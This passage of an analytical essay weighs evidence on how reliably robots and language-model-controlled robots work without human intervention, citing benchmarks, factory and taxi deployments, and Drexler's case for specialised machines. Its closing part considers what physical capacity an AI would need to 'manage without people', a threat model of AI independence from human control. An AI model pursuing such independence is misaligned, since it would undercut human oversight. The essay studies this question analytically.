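Company videos are poor evidence that robots can work unsupervised, because they show a robot succeeding once but not how often it failed. Physical Intelligence took on a challenge, praised by Brooks, to do chores that an eight-year-old can do. eWeek's *The Robot Olympics Put Household Chores to the Test* reports that the firm's robots turned a key in a lock, washed a frying pan and opened a thin plastic bag, and that the firm says nobody was controlling them. That is impressive for simple grippers, but it doesn't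 show how reliably the robots would do such tasks through a day of factory work.

*The Embodiment Gap in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) found that many research papers do not state how often people stepped in during a test or how the robot recovered from failures. *Habilis-β* (2026) uses a more useful test, which has a robot repeat its task for a fixed time and counts how often it needs human help.

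The Physical AI Leaderboard (PhAIL) has compared AI-controlled robots with humans on a simple warehouse job, moving items from one bin to another. *Introducing PhAIL* describes how four AI models each controlled the same robot arm, fitted with a two-fingered gripper, for hundreds of runs. The operator did not know which model was running. In April 2026, the best model moved items at 5% of the human rate and needed a person's help about every four minutes (*Nebius Build Berlin*, 2026).

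At that rate, it would take 20 robots to match one worker, and together they would need help about five times a minute. The person helping them would get more done by moving the items instead. These were openly available models on one arm, so the best private systems may do much better, and the technology changes a lot in eight months. Still, this was one of the easier jobs in a warehouse.

General-purpose language models have since become surprisingly good at controlling robots. In *AgentRoboCritic*, Du, Kuang and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra state the purpose of each movement, then checked whether the movement had worked. Across 12 sets of tasks, some in simulation and some on real robots, only 0.2% of the model's failed actions involved targeting the wrong object. It mostly failed at gripping things and, in tasks with tight tolerances, at lining parts up.

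It also often recovered from failed actions, eventually correcting 58% of them. About half of its successful attempts included at least one failed action. It completed the task 75% of the time when no actions failed and 40% of the time after one or two failures. Astra was also the judge, which is a weakness, although it agreed closely with people on a sample of 400 actions.

These results complicate the dispute between Cotra and Lee. Astra usually picks the right action but fails to carry it out physically. The robot's body doesn't seem to be the only cause, because Astra also fails to grip things in simulation, where motors don't wear out. It may lack fast, fine control and the sense of touch that such control depends on, which is partly a software problem and partly a hardware one.

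Slowness is another problem for large models. *Roboclock* (2026) is a set of 60 timed tasks. Google's Gemini 4 Argon succeeded at 18.8% of the medium-difficulty tasks when the clock stopped while it was thinking, but at only 3.3% when the clock kept running. In *World In-Context Learning for Agentic Robot Manipulation* (2026), GPT-6.1 Sol completed about 83% of 1,000 simulated attempts, but the median attempt took 6.4 minutes, and waiting for the model accounted for about 80% of the time. Faster chips or smaller models could shorten these waits without any change to the robot, so this obstacle may not last long.

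A robot's speed matters less when nobody is waiting for the work. In a 2026 review of what robots can do by themselves, Epoch AI puts them at 3 to 10 times slower than people but considers this less of an obstacle than adapting to new places and tasks. A robot working 20 hours a day does almost as much as a person does in one shift if it is three times slower, but only two hours' worth if it is ten times slower. Binder's growth calculation assumed that each robot would do the work of about four people.

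The best-documented long deployment was at a BMW plant in South Carolina, where a humanoid made by Figure moved sheet-metal parts for eleven months, until November 2025. Interesting Engineering gives Figure's totals as more than 90,000 parts and 1,250 hours, or about 72 parts an hour, and BMW has not disputed them. The article also describes daily ten-hour shifts, but 1,250 hours is only 125 such shifts, roughly half the working days in eleven months. The robot could do one repetitive job for a long time, but the totals do not measure how often a person had to help it.

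Robots already in wide use still rely on people for small tasks. Waymo's taxis drive themselves but cannot close their own doors, and Brooks describes an app through which the company pays people about $20 to close a door that a passenger has left open. When the power failed across much of San Francisco in December 2025, the cars came to more than 7,000 dark traffic lights and sometimes sent requests to remote workers to confirm that it was safe to go. The requests piled up, and stationary cars blocked junctions. Waymo has since changed its software to rely less on such requests.

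### Machines that look nothing like people

Most of this evidence is about robots that imitate human workers. Drexler argues in *Toward deep automation* that factories have little use for such robots, because mass production splits a job into simple motions and assigns each to a specialised machine. Suppose a product takes 1,000 motions. If every motion takes the same time, a line of 1,000 single-motion machines finishes as many products as 1,000 general-purpose robots that each make whole products. If each simple machine costs a hundredth as much as a robot and works ten times as fast, the line makes 1,000 times as much for the same money.

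Those figures are only an illustration, but they show why a low count of humanoids could be falsely reassuring. The work of designing a new set of machines for each product holds this kind of automation back, and Drexler expects AI to take over much of that work. Production could then grow very quickly with very few humanoids. Robotic arms have shown no such boom so far, with output doubling about every eight years, although many of the machines Drexler has in mind are too simple to be counted as robots.

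A high count of robots could also mislead. If factories made a million humanoids next year and most of them went to laboratories and trade shows, AI would depend on people as much as before.

Drexler considers flexible, human-like work one of the least important parts of automation because people do it rarely, to set up a production line rather than to run it. That is reasonable if the goal is cheap goods, but an AI that had to manage without people would still need those rare jobs done, since a line that nobody can repair eventually stops. Specialised machines might greatly reduce the number of general-purpose robots it needed, perhaps to a few million that travelled around making repairs. Factories could probably build that many within a few years of a surge in demand. But these robots would spend their time on unfamiliar repairs in awkward places, which is the work today's robots do worst.
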